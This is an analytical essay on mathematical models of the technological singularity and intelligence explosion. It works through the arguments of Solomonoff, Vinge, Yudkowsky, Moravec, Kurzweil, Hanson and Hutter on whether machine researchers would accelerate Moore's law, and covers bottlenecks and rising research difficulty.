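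Solomonoff guessed that in 1985 hardware equivalent to one human brain would cost $10 million. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion, but the price would fall to $100 million after forty years. If people then spent $10 million a year on these machines, the size of the community would become infinite 11 years later, in about 2036.

Most of that growth comes at the very end. In the solution to his equation, the community takes more than five years to double and almost ten to grow tenfold, then passes 100 times its original size about six weeks before the singularity. He relied only on the factor of 100, since he took the infinity as a sign that the equations were no longer valid. He thought their weakest part was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required new technologies such as the transistor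 and the integrated circuit.

Even if each of these machines thinks only at human speed, having many of them speeds up research. Solomonoff suggested in an afterthought that counting the machines understated the effect, because the parts of one large machine could share what they know far more fully than two scientists can by talking.

### Faster researchers and the 36-month series

Vinge (1993) paid more attention to the speed of thought. In *The Singularity*, he expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, based largely on the hardware trend. He argued that progress would then be much faster and would include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this with people's advantage over natural selection. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas people try out possibilities in their heads and solve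 many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that did the same at much higher speeds would outpace people in turn. He therefore expected the old models to fail once superhuman intelligence arrived.

Yudkowsky put a similar idea as simple arithmetic in a 1996 essay. In a revised version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, Yudkowsky (2001) opens by asking what happens to a two-year doubling time when AIs running on computers do the research. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the lines that follow, which state that computing speed doubles every two years, then restate this as every two years of work and finally as every two subjective years of work. In the last version, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, so the series adds up to four years.

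Yudkowsky later called everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete, but he returned to this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. There he starts from human researchers who double computing speed every 18 months, then supposes that the researchers themselves run on the computers. Each doubling still takes 18 months of subjective time. But each new generation of chips makes the researchers think twice as fast, so each doubling takes half the calendar time of the one before.

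| Doubling | Researchers' speed during it | Calendar time it takes | Total calendar time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2nd | 2 | 9 months | 27 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 4.5 months | 31.5 months |
| 4th | 8 | 2.25 months | 33.75 months |
| 10th | 512 | about 1 day | about 36 months, less a day |
| 20th | 524,288 | about 90 seconds | just under 36 months |

A series in which each term is half the last adds up to twice its first term, so the total never exceeds 36 months, however many doublings are added. The researchers experience 18 months for every doubling, so their own total has no limit. If they moved to faster chips continuously, instead of waiting for each full doubling, the limit would come sooner, after 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26 months.

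Yudkowsky did not present the 36 months as a forecast. He concluded from the series that researchers who think faster as chips improve should improve chips much faster than human researchers do under Moore's law, whatever the exact shape of the curve.

Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is human in every way except speed. He thought speed alone left out the most important part of superintelligence, and asked whether a dog's mind run for a thousand dog-years would produce any human insight. But the time-scale objection requires only weak superhumanity, because people already know how to design chips and only need to do it faster.

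### Moravec's equations

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out a version in which knowledge and computing feed each other. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and chose units that made all the constants disappear. He assumed that each independent advance multiplies the effect of the others. A better algorithm might halve the work, a better chip layout might double the computation from the same number of gates, and a better circuit might fit twice as many gates in the same space. Together these three advances make a computer eight times as fast. Adding to knowledge therefore multiplies speed, which gives

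V = exp(W)

If a constant number of people work at a steady pace, knowledge grows at a steady rate. Then dW/dt = 1, so W = t and V = exp(t), which is Moore's law.

If computers do all the work instead, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V = exp(W). Moving W to one side gives exp(−W) dW = dt. Integrating both sides, and setting the clock so that the constant is zero, gives exp(−W) = −t, and therefore

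V = −1/t

Here, time t counts down to zero. Speed is 0.1 when ten units remain, 1 when one unit remains and 10 when a tenth of a unit remains. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, as in the 36-month series, so speed becomes infinite at t = 0.

Moravec thought it most realistic that people would keep working at their old pace while computers gradually overtook them. That makes dW/dt = 1 + V, with the solution

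V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1)

Far from the singularity, this is almost the same as Moore's law. To see how close, suppose the human-driven part doubles computing every 18 months.

| Time left before the singularity | Computing compared with the old trend | Doubling time at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.01 times | 17.8 months |
| 5 years | 1.11 times | 16.2 months |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 10.9 months |
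| 1 year | 2.7 times | 6.7 months |
| 1 month | 26 times | 3 weeks |

A forecaster would have little chance of noticing the change five years ahead. Epoch AI's interval for the doubling time of recent chips, for example, is almost a year wide.

Moravec admitted that the assumption V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of multiplying its effect, and searching through more knowledge takes more computing. He therefore tried weaker assumptions. The model still produced a singularity when speed grew only as the exponential of the square root of W, or of its fourth root, and even when each computer's power and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge, so that V = W². He got ordinary exponential growth only when total computing grew in proportion to knowledge, V = W.

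The boundary turned out to be narrower still. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced both quantities with a single one, x, that grows at a rate equal to its own size raised to a power slightly above 1:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), starting from x = 1

The solution is

x = (n/(n − t))^n

which becomes infinite at t = n. With n = 1 the power is 2 and the singularity comes after one unit of time. With n = 100 the power is 1.01 and it comes after a hundred. As n grows, the singularity moves further into the future and the curve approaches exp(t), but for any finite n it is still there.

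This equation also shows why early data cannot reveal a singularity. The growth rate at time t is n/(n − t) times its starting value. A tenth of the way to the singularity, the rate is only 11% higher than at the start, which a forecaster could easily attribute to noise or to the choice of chips. Halfway there, the rate has doubled. The forecaster needs to know whether the power is 1 or 1.01, but the difference becomes clear only after much of the time to the singularity has passed.

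An exponential fit to old data is therefore weak evidence that growth will remain exponential. It also isn't evidence of a singularity, since truly exponential growth would produce the same data.

### Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil discussed these equations with Moravec and Vinge. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) quotes part of his answer. Kurzweil found it hard to justify a power greater than 1 on theoretical grounds. He thought the value of a network or database grows with the logarithm of its size. He wrote that the internet did not become twice as valuable to him when its number of users doubled. On this view, if computing grows exponentially, useful knowledge grows only linearly, because the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line.

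Twice as many users also means twice as many people to serve, so Kurzweil put the total value of a network of n people at n log n. Moravec had already solved an equation of this kind:

dx/dt = x(1 + log x), which gives x = exp(exp(t) − 1)

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially but x never becomes infinite. It also follows from Moravec's 1999 model if people contribute as before and computers contribute log V instead of V. Kurzweil thought measurements might be enough to support a double exponential, and he tentatively ruled out anything faster because he considered infinite information very unlikely.

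His equation removes the infinity but does not restore a fixed doubling time. In three of Moravec's time units, ordinary exponential growth multiplies computing by 20, while the double exponential multiplies it by about 190 million. A small change to the equation also brings the infinity back. If the factor (1 + log x) is squared, the singularity returns at t = 1.

Kurzweil's measurements don't show which equation is right. The doubling time he found fell from three years in the first half of the twentieth century to one year by 2001. If it continued to fall in a straight line, it would reach zero in the mid-2030s, which would be a singularity. If it fell by the same proportion every decade, growth would be double exponential and the doubling time would never reach zero. Later data fit neither pattern, because Epoch AI's most recent doubling time, 1.7 years, is longer than Kurzweil's figure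 for 2001.

Sandberg also questioned the assumption behind Kurzweil's double exponential, that the resources available for computing grow exponentially regardless of what happens to knowledge. He saw no clear reason why better knowledge should not also enlarge the economy that pays for those resources, and if it does, even slightly, the model produces a singularity again. He argued that an infinity in a growth model probably means that the system will switch to another kind of growth, or that something the model leaves out will start to matter, rather than that growth will become infinite. Physicists likewise take the infinities in Newton's equations for gravity to mark the limits of the theory.

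Kurzweil gave a quite different defence in 2001, when Yudkowsky questioned him in person about a chart of computing per dollar. The chart showed the power of a $1,000 computer rising from the equivalent of one brain to a thousand and then a billion, all on the same historical trend. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a trend that humans had produced to a time when some minds had a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence was exactly what would keep Moore's law going, and seemed to suggest that progress would get harder as fast as intelligence increased. Yudkowsky cautions that the answer was off the cuff and that Kurzweil may have changed his mind since.

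The history of chipmaking gives this answer some support. Moravec's version of Moore's law assumes a constant number of researchers, but Yudkowsky himself reports that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of chips. The extra effort only kept the trend steady, so each step must have been harder than the last. If that continues, faster researchers might also only keep the trend steady.

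Whether machine researchers would speed up progress depends on how quickly the difficulty rises. Suppose that each doubling of computing power makes the next one 2^a times as much work. If machine researchers also think twice as fast after each doubling, the next doubling takes 2^(a − 1) times as long in calendar time. If a = 0, each doubling takes half as long as the last, which gives the 36-month series. If a = 1, the two effects cancel and doublings keep coming every 18 months, as Kurzweil suggested. If a is greater than 1, progress slows down.

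Human history gives a rough value for a. For a steady trend, effort must grow just fast enough to keep up with the difficulty, so a is the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of computing power. Yudkowsky states that computing power doubled in less time than investment did, which puts a below 1. If effort had doubled every six years and computing power every two, a would be one third. Each doubling would then take 63% as long as the last, and if the first took 18 months, the singularity would come after about 49 months instead of 36. Kurzweil's answer requires a to be 1, but the only evidence offered in this exchange suggests a lower value. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* depends on much the same comparison for AI software.

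### Trusting the curve or its causes

Yudkowsky allowed that Kurzweil's answer could be defended on the grounds that Moore's law has held through many generations of hardware, while nobody has any experience of superintelligence. By this argument, the measured curve deserves more trust than any theory about what drives it. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning the outside view, which means predicting a case from the record of similar cases and ignoring its particular details. In planning experiments, people predict more accurately when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall when they finished last year. Picturing the details makes their estimates more optimistic and less accurate.

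Robin Hanson was the main advocate of the outside view in this debate. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he complained that most writing about the singularity imagines in detail how it might happen, and that people forget how quickly errors pile up in such stories. He looked instead at the historical record, which shows long periods of steady growth with rare, sudden changes to a faster mode. He counted perhaps four such changes so far, with the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their timing he concluded that another might be due within a century and would cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month.

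Sandberg reports that Hanson fitted the history of world production with a hunting mode that doubled every 224,000 years, a farming mode that doubled every 909 years and an industrial mode that doubled every 6.3 years. Farming growth was thus about 246 times as fast as hunting growth, and industrial growth about 144 times as fast as farming growth. Another speedup of either size would shorten the 6.3-year doubling time to between 9 and 16 days. Yudkowsky puts the current world economy's doubling time at about fifteen years, and starting from that figure gives 22 to 38 days. Hanson's range is therefore a fair reading of his data, but it relies on only two ratios.

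Kurzweil and Hanson both rely on measured growth, but Kurzweil expects the computing trend to continue, while Hanson expects the whole economy to leave its old trend. Hanson's outside view therefore does not support Kurzweil's. Someone on the blog *Less Wrong* reached a third answer by comparing the singularity with past beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly come true 0% of the time. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, called this "reference class tennis". The outside view works for Christmas shopping because one December is much like another. Minds that run on computers differ more from anything in these records than the recorded cases differ from one another, so the choice of comparison determines the forecast.

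In a comment on the post, Hanson objected that he had given many arguments besides this one projection. He agreed that there is no sharp line between inside and outside views, and said the important question was how well grounded an argument's concepts are.

Yudkowsky based his side of the argument on the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. While the Federal Reserve was trying to hold inflation down, economists had observed that unemployment was low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve. When the Federal Reserve let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation and the relationship changed. Lucas concluded that to predict the effects of a new policy, economists should model what people want and what constrains them, because a relationship that depends on the old policy may not hold under the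 new one.

On this argument, Moore's law depends on researchers who think at human speed, as the Phillips curve depended on the Federal Reserve. Yudkowsky's most extreme case is a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, which he considered physically possible because nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. If chips still doubled every 18 months of calendar time, it would spend 1.5 million subjective years on each generation. That is hard to believe unless something other than thinking limits how fast chips improve.

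The example makes a change in the trend very likely but gives little indication of how large the change would be. The models depend on knowledge and difficulty, which nobody measures directly. Hanson had warned in 2008 that people can invent such concepts far too easily, and he wanted the concepts to prove useful on familiar problems before anyone applied them to remote ones. Yudkowsky conceded that his model made only vague qualitative predictions. He thought Hanson claimed more than anyone could know by forecasting the next doubling time, but admitted that this complaint came close to saying "I don't know, so you can't know either!"

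Human population allows a test of both approaches. Sandberg recounts that several researchers found it had followed C/(T − t), the same kind of curve that Moravec derived, which becomes infinite in the year T. The economist Michael Kremer published a model in 1993 with a plausible mechanism, in which more people produce more inventions and better technology feeds more people. But since about 1970 population has fallen below the curve. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen attributes this to parents investing more in each child instead of having more children.

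The measured curve had fitted the data for a very long time, but anyone who trusted it would have gone wrong after 1970. The Lucas critique explains the failure, since the behaviour behind the curve changed. Using a causal model does not by itself prevent such errors. Kremer's equations, in the form Sandberg gives, lead to the same kind of infinity as the curve because they leave out this change in how people live. A model of machine researchers could easily leave out something just as important.

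A forecaster can still use both the measured curve and a causal model. Moore's law held through several kinds of hardware, which suggests that the curve deserves more trust than any theory of how difficult progress will be, as long as people do the research. Once machines do it, the main reason to trust the old curve is gone, and even a crude causal model is a better guide to the direction of change.

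### What the objection requires

The objection requires difficulty to rise more slowly than computing power, and machines to do the research rather than just assist with it. It does not require an infinity, a mind cleverer than a human one or Moravec's rule that V = exp(W). Assistance alone has not led to runaway growth, although engineers have always used the latest computers to design the next ones. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined giving Intel's engineers only computers from 1998, or sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that neither would dramatically change the pace of Moore's law, though he noted that he did not work at Intel. If he was right, human thinking set the pace, and better tools alone would not greatly shorten the doubling time.

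Vinge thought tools mattered more. In one of his scenarios, brains turn out to be far more powerful than expected, engineers cannot automate the design of new chips, and hardware progress levels off in the early 2000s. If Vinge was right, engineers were already using some of the growing power of computers to sustain Moore's law, a view closer to what Kurzweil said in 2001.

The 36-month series also assumes that chips twice as good make every researcher think twice as fast. Since clock speeds levelled off in about 2004, chips have improved mostly by doing more things at once, which would make it easier to run more researchers than to run faster ones. Solomonoff's equations require only more researchers, but Yudkowsky doubted that more researchers are as good as faster ones, and quoted the programmers' saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month. On his view, chip progress since 2004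 supports the series less well than earlier progress did.

Finally, the objection assumes that the pace of progress depends on how much thinking gets done, not on the calendar. The semiconductor industry planned its work around Moore's law, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption. Yudkowsky suggested that Intel might have adjusted its research spending to stay on schedule as the difficulty of the research rose and fell, though he did not know how to check. Some steps also take calendar time however fast the researchers think. For example, the twentieth doubling in the 36-month series takes about 90 seconds, which is too short for any factory to build a chip.

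How much this matters depends on which date one wants to forecast. In Moravec's mixed model, computers contribute as much to research as people do when V reaches 1. With an 18-month doubling time, their earlier contributions bring that date forward by exactly 18 months, which is less than most errors in the threshold would move it. Kurzweil's date for the singularity is much more sensitive, because it depends on about 30 doublings between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, after the year when he expects machines to match people. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, all 30 would take less than twice as long as the first.

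## What would hold back researchers who think faster, 2008 to 2020

The physical case for very fast minds rests on how slow neurons are. Yudkowsky gives their firing rate as 2 to 200 times a second and the speed of their signals as 1 to 100 metres a second. A 3-gigahertz processor takes three billion steps a second, and signals in an optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light. These figures are the basis for his example of the millionfold faster mind that does a year's thinking in 31 seconds. In about 21 hours, it could do 2,400 years' thinking, roughly the time between Socrates' birth and Turing's death.

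Heat does not rule this out either. Physics sets a minimum energy for any operation that destroys a bit of information, and the brain's 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ such operations a second at room temperature. Yudkowsky assumes 10¹⁴ synapses, each active about once a second, so the limit allows about 70 million operations per synaptic event. A brain running a million times faster on the same power could still use about 70 operations per event.

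Computers can also complete far more steps in sequence than brains can in the same time. According to neuroscientists' "hundred-step rule", anything a person does in a second can take at most about a hundred sequential steps, however many neurons work in parallel, because a neuron fires only about a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky estimates that a 2013 processor could do about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day. Each of those steps is very simple, so the comparison doesn't show how fast a thinking program would run, only that physics would allow it to run much faster than a brain. Most of the arguments about faster researchers concern the parts of research other than thinking.

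### Steps that faster thinking cannot shorten

Computer designers met a version of this problem when they began linking processors together. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the remaining part soon takes most of the time. The same reasoning applies to any job that speeds up only in part. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

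speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). If 90% of a job can be sped up, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast.

Suppose each generation of chips is twice as good as the last and takes nine months of thought followed by nine months of fabrication and testing. (The even split is only an illustration.) Researchers who run on the chips they design think twice as fast after each generation, so their thinking time halves with each generation, but fabrication and testing still take nine months.

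| Doubling | Thought | Fabrication and testing | Total calendar time so far | Total if everything sped up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2nd | 4.5 months | 9 months | 31.5 months | 27 months |
| 3rd | 2.25 months | 9 months | 42.75 months | 31.5 months |
| 10th | about 13 hours | 9 months | 9 years | just under 36 months |
| 20th | about 45 seconds | 9 months | 16.5 years | just under 36 months |

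The doubling time falls from 18 months towards a minimum of nine. Each doubling adds at least nine months, so the total time grows without limit and there is no finite-time singularity. Computing power settles into ordinary exponential growth at twice the old pace.

Any fixed delay in each doubling removes the infinity, but the forecast still depends heavily on how long the delay is. The 30 doublings that Kurzweil needed between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s would take 45 years at the old pace of 18 months each. They would take 24 years if fabrication accounted for nine of the original 18 months, and a little over five years if it accounted for one. A serial bottleneck (a step that must wait for another and that faster thinking cannot shorten) can therefore rule out a singularity and still leave the old trend useless as a forecast.

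The nine-month version is also slower than Kurzweil's forecast, which required a doubling about every five months. Faster thinking could meet his schedule only if a single generation of chips brought more than one doubling. That might be possible, because researchers with centuries of subjective time between production runs could plan several generations ahead and build only the last, provided they could work out what would happen in the generations they skipped.

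Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion* avoids the bottleneck by supposing that robotics would give the fast researchers equally fast hands and senses. He called the whole scenario unrealistic. He then considered a ten-year stall in chip progress from 2020 to 2030. Researchers who had started running on their own chips in 2008 would have gone through eight doublings before reaching the stall and would be thinking 256 times faster, so they would get through it in about two weeks of calendar time. If robots were the limit, he wrote, the equation should use the rate at which robots improve instead of the rate for chips.

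### Waiting for instruments

Research involves more waiting in some fields than in others. Yudkowsky gives theoretical mathematics as an example of a field limited only by thinking speed. Particle physics, which depends on accelerators that take years to build, is at the other extreme, along with the parts of astronomy that need space telescopes. He wrote that doubling the speed of every astronomer would just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. Sensors and machinery have also improved more slowly than computers, so researchers who kept getting faster would spend a growing share of their time waiting.

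He replies that the present balance reflects what money can buy. Nobody can buy a researcher a faster brain, and while brains are slow there is little reason to pay for faster instruments. Once instruments became the limit, investment would move to them. He argues that thinking is usually the limit now, since most laboratories close overnight so that their staff can sleep, whereas accelerators and large telescopes are booked for every minute.

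The overnight test supports a much smaller speed-up than his argument needs. A laboratory that works eight hours a day could at most triple its use of equipment by working around the clock. After that, it would need more or faster equipment. Chip manufacture is already close to its limit by the same test, because chip factories run day and night.

Yudkowsky also gives the counter-argument that people and machines take much longer to build an instrument than to rewrite an algorithm. Such delays might hold growth to a manageable pace, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's reactor. He thought a superintelligence might avoid these delays if it could predict protein structures by thought alone, since it could then order custom proteins from existing laboratories and use them to build molecular machinery "very soon thereafter".

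Part of this has since happened. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the protein structures in an international competition with an accuracy close to that of laboratory measurements. Molecular machinery of the kind he described has not followed. This doesn't refute him, because AlphaFold is not a superintelligence and designing a useful protein is a different problem from predicting the shape of a given one. But it suggests that there were more steps between the prediction and the machinery than he allowed for. AlphaFold also learned from well over 100,000 measured structures, which supports his point that a fast mind could do a lot with existing data, although gathering that data took laboratories decades of slow work.

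By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected faster chips to matter much. He thought an AI would improve its own algorithms and spread onto existing computers, because waiting for a new generation of factories would be a poor investment by comparison. This version of the time-scale objection largely avoids the fabrication bottleneck, but it concerns software progress and is less relevant to hardware trends such as Moore's law.

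### Research that keeps getting harder

Faster researchers might also find their problems getting harder. Kurzweil answered Yudkowsky that the old trend would continue. If each doubling of computing makes the next one 2^a times as much work, that answer holds only if a is 1.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to sustain Moore's law. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by 6.8% a year, or by half every ten years. The headline figure was the same in the version published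 in the *American Economic Review* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020).

They describe the relationship with the equation

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

where A is the number of transistors on a chip, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. Doubling A makes the next doubling 2^β times as much work, so β is the same quantity as a. Transistor numbers grew by 35% a year and research productivity fell by about 7% a year, which gives 7/35, or 0.2.

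This is far below 1, the value Kurzweil's answer requires. For a to be 1, research effort would have had to grow as fast as the number of transistors, which rose about three millionfold over those 43 years. With a at 0.2, researchers who ran on their own chips and had no bottlenecks would finish each doubling in 57% of the time the previous one took. They would reach the singularity after 42 months instead of 36.

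Rising difficulty matters much more for researchers who get a single boost in speed. If engineers suddenly thought twice as fast and then stayed at that speed, with no growth in their numbers, the doubling time would halve at first. It would then lengthen by about 15% with every doubling, and after five doublings it would be back where it started. The trend stays faster only if engineers keep getting faster or more numerous.

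The same arithmetic applies to human engineers, and it weakens the usual extrapolation of Moore's law. If the research staff had stayed constant, the doubling time would have lengthened about fourfold over ten doublings. A forecaster who extends the past trend is therefore also assuming that companies will keep doubling their research effort every decade.

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues dispute both the definition of an idea and the 18-fold figure. Bloom and his co-authors treat an idea as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold over the same period. That is a good reason to be careful with the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find", but it doesn't affect *a*, which depends only on how fast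 effort and transistor numbers grew.

Their other criticism does affect a. Only about a tenth of Intel's patents in the 2010s concerned semiconductors, and Bloom and colleagues report that leaving out unrelated research reduces the increase in research effort from 18-fold to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues reduce it to 4-fold by assuming that half the remaining research was on semiconductors for other purposes, such as solar cells. If the average researcher had also become a quarter as productive because the most talented people had moved to software, the increase would disappear. Guzey and colleagues do not believe that effort stayed constant, but offer the exercise to show how fragile the estimate is.

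| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971 to 2014 | Value of a | Singularity after (no bottlenecks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guzey and colleagues, with the talent adjustment | none | 0 | 36 months |
| Bloom and colleagues, semiconductor patents only | 8-fold | 0.14 | 40 months |
| Bloom and colleagues, main estimate | 18-fold | 0.19 | 42 months |
| Bloom and colleagues, Intel alone | 347-fold | 0.39 | 52 months |

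Intel's figure is so high largely because the company was tiny in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research. Even with that figure, *a* is well below 1, so the dispute over the size of the increase matters little to the time-scale objection, at least for chips.

Rising research difficulty would matter more in other fields. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4 for the American economy as a whole and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields, and their estimate for semiconductors is lower than for almost everything else they studied. In a field where β is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last even if the researchers' speed doubles every time. The semiconductor estimate also comes from a period when smaller transistors were always physically possible, so it can't be used to predict how difficulty will rise as that stops being true.

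The 18-fold increase counts more researchers rather than faster ones, which leaves some doubt about what it measures. A thousand people may duplicate work that one person with a thousand times as long would do only once. Bloom and his co-authors estimated that research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, but by 5.1% when they assumed that doubling the number of researchers multiplied their output by only 1.7.

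Yudkowsky suspected that science gains very little from extra people. He cited a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, playing alone, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example. If Yudkowsky is right, some of the apparent rise in difficulty comes from crowding among researchers, and faster researchers would do better than the estimates in the table.

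### Computers already help to design computers

Counting researchers leaves out their tools, which improved enormously over the same period. Tim Tyler, who often argued with Yudkowsky online, thought this undermined the whole objection. Chip engineers already use computers, so better computers were speeding up research throughout the history of Moore's law. On this view, the old trend already includes that effect, and there is no reason to expect a faster trend.

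Yudkowsky wrote *Sustained Strong Recursion* partly in reply to Tyler. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from 1998 or 2018 would change the doubling time from 18 months to only about 19 or 17 months, respectively. He then imagined that the engineers were programs running on Intel's chips. Chips from six doublings ahead would make their whole economy run 64 times faster, but the only change they would notice is that the planets seemed to move more slowly.

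He compared the engineers who merely use computers to someone who buys a single bond and spends the interest every year. The bond raises that person's income once. Income would grow exponentially only if the person used the interest to buy more bonds.

One commenter replied that nobody could design a modern chip on 1998 hardware, because engineers have to simulate the circuits before making them. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old computers together and would hardly notice the cost. Another commenter thought the hard part was getting smaller circuits to work reliably. None of them claimed to work at Intel, so the answer to the thought experiment remained a guess. By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved a little towards his critics' view, noting that Intel's largest desktop processors had more than two billion transistors and that human engineers could no longer design such chips without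 computer assistance.

At the pace of Moore's law, the computers of 2018 would be about a hundred times faster than those of 2008. If they shortened the doubling time only from 18 months to 17, as he guessed, then by Amdahl's law the engineers must have spent about 6% of their schedule waiting for computers. Even with so little waiting, computers a hundred times slower would have stretched the 18 months to almost ten years, unless Intel bought far more of them. His guess of 19 months therefore depends on the simulations dividing well among many old machines, so the first commenter had a point.

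Tyler's observation is correct, but his conclusion does not follow from it. Suppose better tools made each engineer more productive with every generation of chips. Those tools would keep improving after machines replaced the engineers, so their effect would be the same before and after. But the work that people had always done at human speed would also start to speed up. If computers took over that work one task at a time, the trend would bend gradually, and some of the bend might already be in the data.

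Hanson objected in the comments that the model was too stark, since it left out items that even the simplest economic growth models include. He added that factors can reinforce one another in a loop without making growth accelerate. Both points are fair, because the model has no costs, wages or factories to pay for, and whether its loop accelerates depends on the difficulty and the delays.

### Linear gains in chess

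Ed Felten, the Princeton computer scientist behind the CITP post on chess ratings, used the ratings to argue that the loop might be very weak. If designing better machines is like chess, where exponentially better computers and algorithms raised ratings only in a straight line, a machine's skill as a designer grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Felten then gets

rate of growth of intelligence = constant × log(intelligence)

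and intelligence at time T grows roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. He found it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns of this kind, though he said nobody could be sure.

Yudkowsky had described a similar possibility, which he called an "intelligence fizzle". Most problems that interest computer scientists require exponentially more computing for each equal improvement in performance, so a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann might achieve only slightly more than one. In that case, chip companies would eventually have too little reason to build new factories. As evidence against a fizzle, he cited human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

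Progress in computer chess looks like a straight line partly because it is measured in Elo points. A lead of 100 points gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. The same programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one for measuring skill at designing machines.

Felten's argument is also about how good a machine's ideas are, while the time-scale objection is about how soon it produces them. A chess program on a computer twice as fast finds the same move in half the time, even if using the full time would improve the move only slightly. Similarly, engineers who think twice as fast would do a year's thinking about chip design in six months. If each doubling of computing adds a fixed number of rating points and the doublings come twice as often, ratings will rise twice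 as fast in calendar time. The chess record is therefore a stronger argument against runaway growth in intelligence than against a faster computing trend.

### If the first machine researchers are slow

The objection assumes that machine researchers will think faster than people, but the first ones might be slower. Yudkowsky considers a project that needs a large share of the world's computing power to run one AI at less than human speed. The project's owners could not easily speed up the AI by buying more computers, and would have to wait for better ones.

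If the first machine researcher is slower than a human, the time-scale objection still applies, but later. If it runs at a tenth of human speed, its speed must double 3.3 times to catch up, which takes about five years at 18 months per doubling. At a hundredth of human speed, it needs ten years. During those years people would still do most of the research, and the old trend would remain a reasonable guide.

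The brain-equivalent figures that Moravec and Kurzweil used are thresholds for speed, since a slower computer can run the same program if it has enough memory and its users are willing to wait. The first thinking machines will therefore be slow if the software is ready before the hardware reaches the threshold. If the software comes last, as Moravec expected, the hardware to run it quickly will already exist.

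Yudkowsky doubted that slowness would give people much protection, though he said he was generally uncertain about this. Even a slow AI would be faster than people at some kinds of thinking, such as arithmetic. An AI that needs enormous amounts of hardware also probably has inefficient algorithms, which leaves more room to speed it up without new chips by improving them. The slow case did not occur, at least for conversation, since the language models of the 2020s usually write faster than people talk.

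### Who would notice a speed explosion

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter accepts the argument that faster researchers would speed up Moore's law, and asks what anyone would see if that happened. He distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow very rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level. He imagines a society of minds, whom he calls insiders, living in a simulated world while ordinary humans watch from outside.

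If the extra computing speeds up the insiders' minds and their simulated world equally, they notice nothing except that the universe outside seems to slow down. People outside would look slower to them, "but not dumber". If computing grew towards infinity at a definite date, the insiders could live through an endless future before that date, and the outside world would seem to them to stop. If they instead used the extra computing to create more insiders, each would be as fast and intelligent as before. Hutter thought the society as a whole might be more capable, as an ant colony is more capable than an ant.

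Insiders would benefit most clearly if their minds sped up and nothing else did. They would have longer to think about each observation, which should improve their decisions, but they would receive less information for every hour of thought. Hutter suspected that anyone can do only so much with a limited amount of information. The fast astronomers with slow telescopes would face this problem.

Outsiders would see events in the simulated world become too fast to follow. For a while they could record the events and play them back in slow motion, falling further behind as they watched. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only crude physical properties such as heat. Even a perfect record might not help, because a society that compressed its information as far as possible would produce data that looks like random noise. Hutter concluded that an intelligence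 explosion could happen without anyone inside or outside the simulation being able to observe it.

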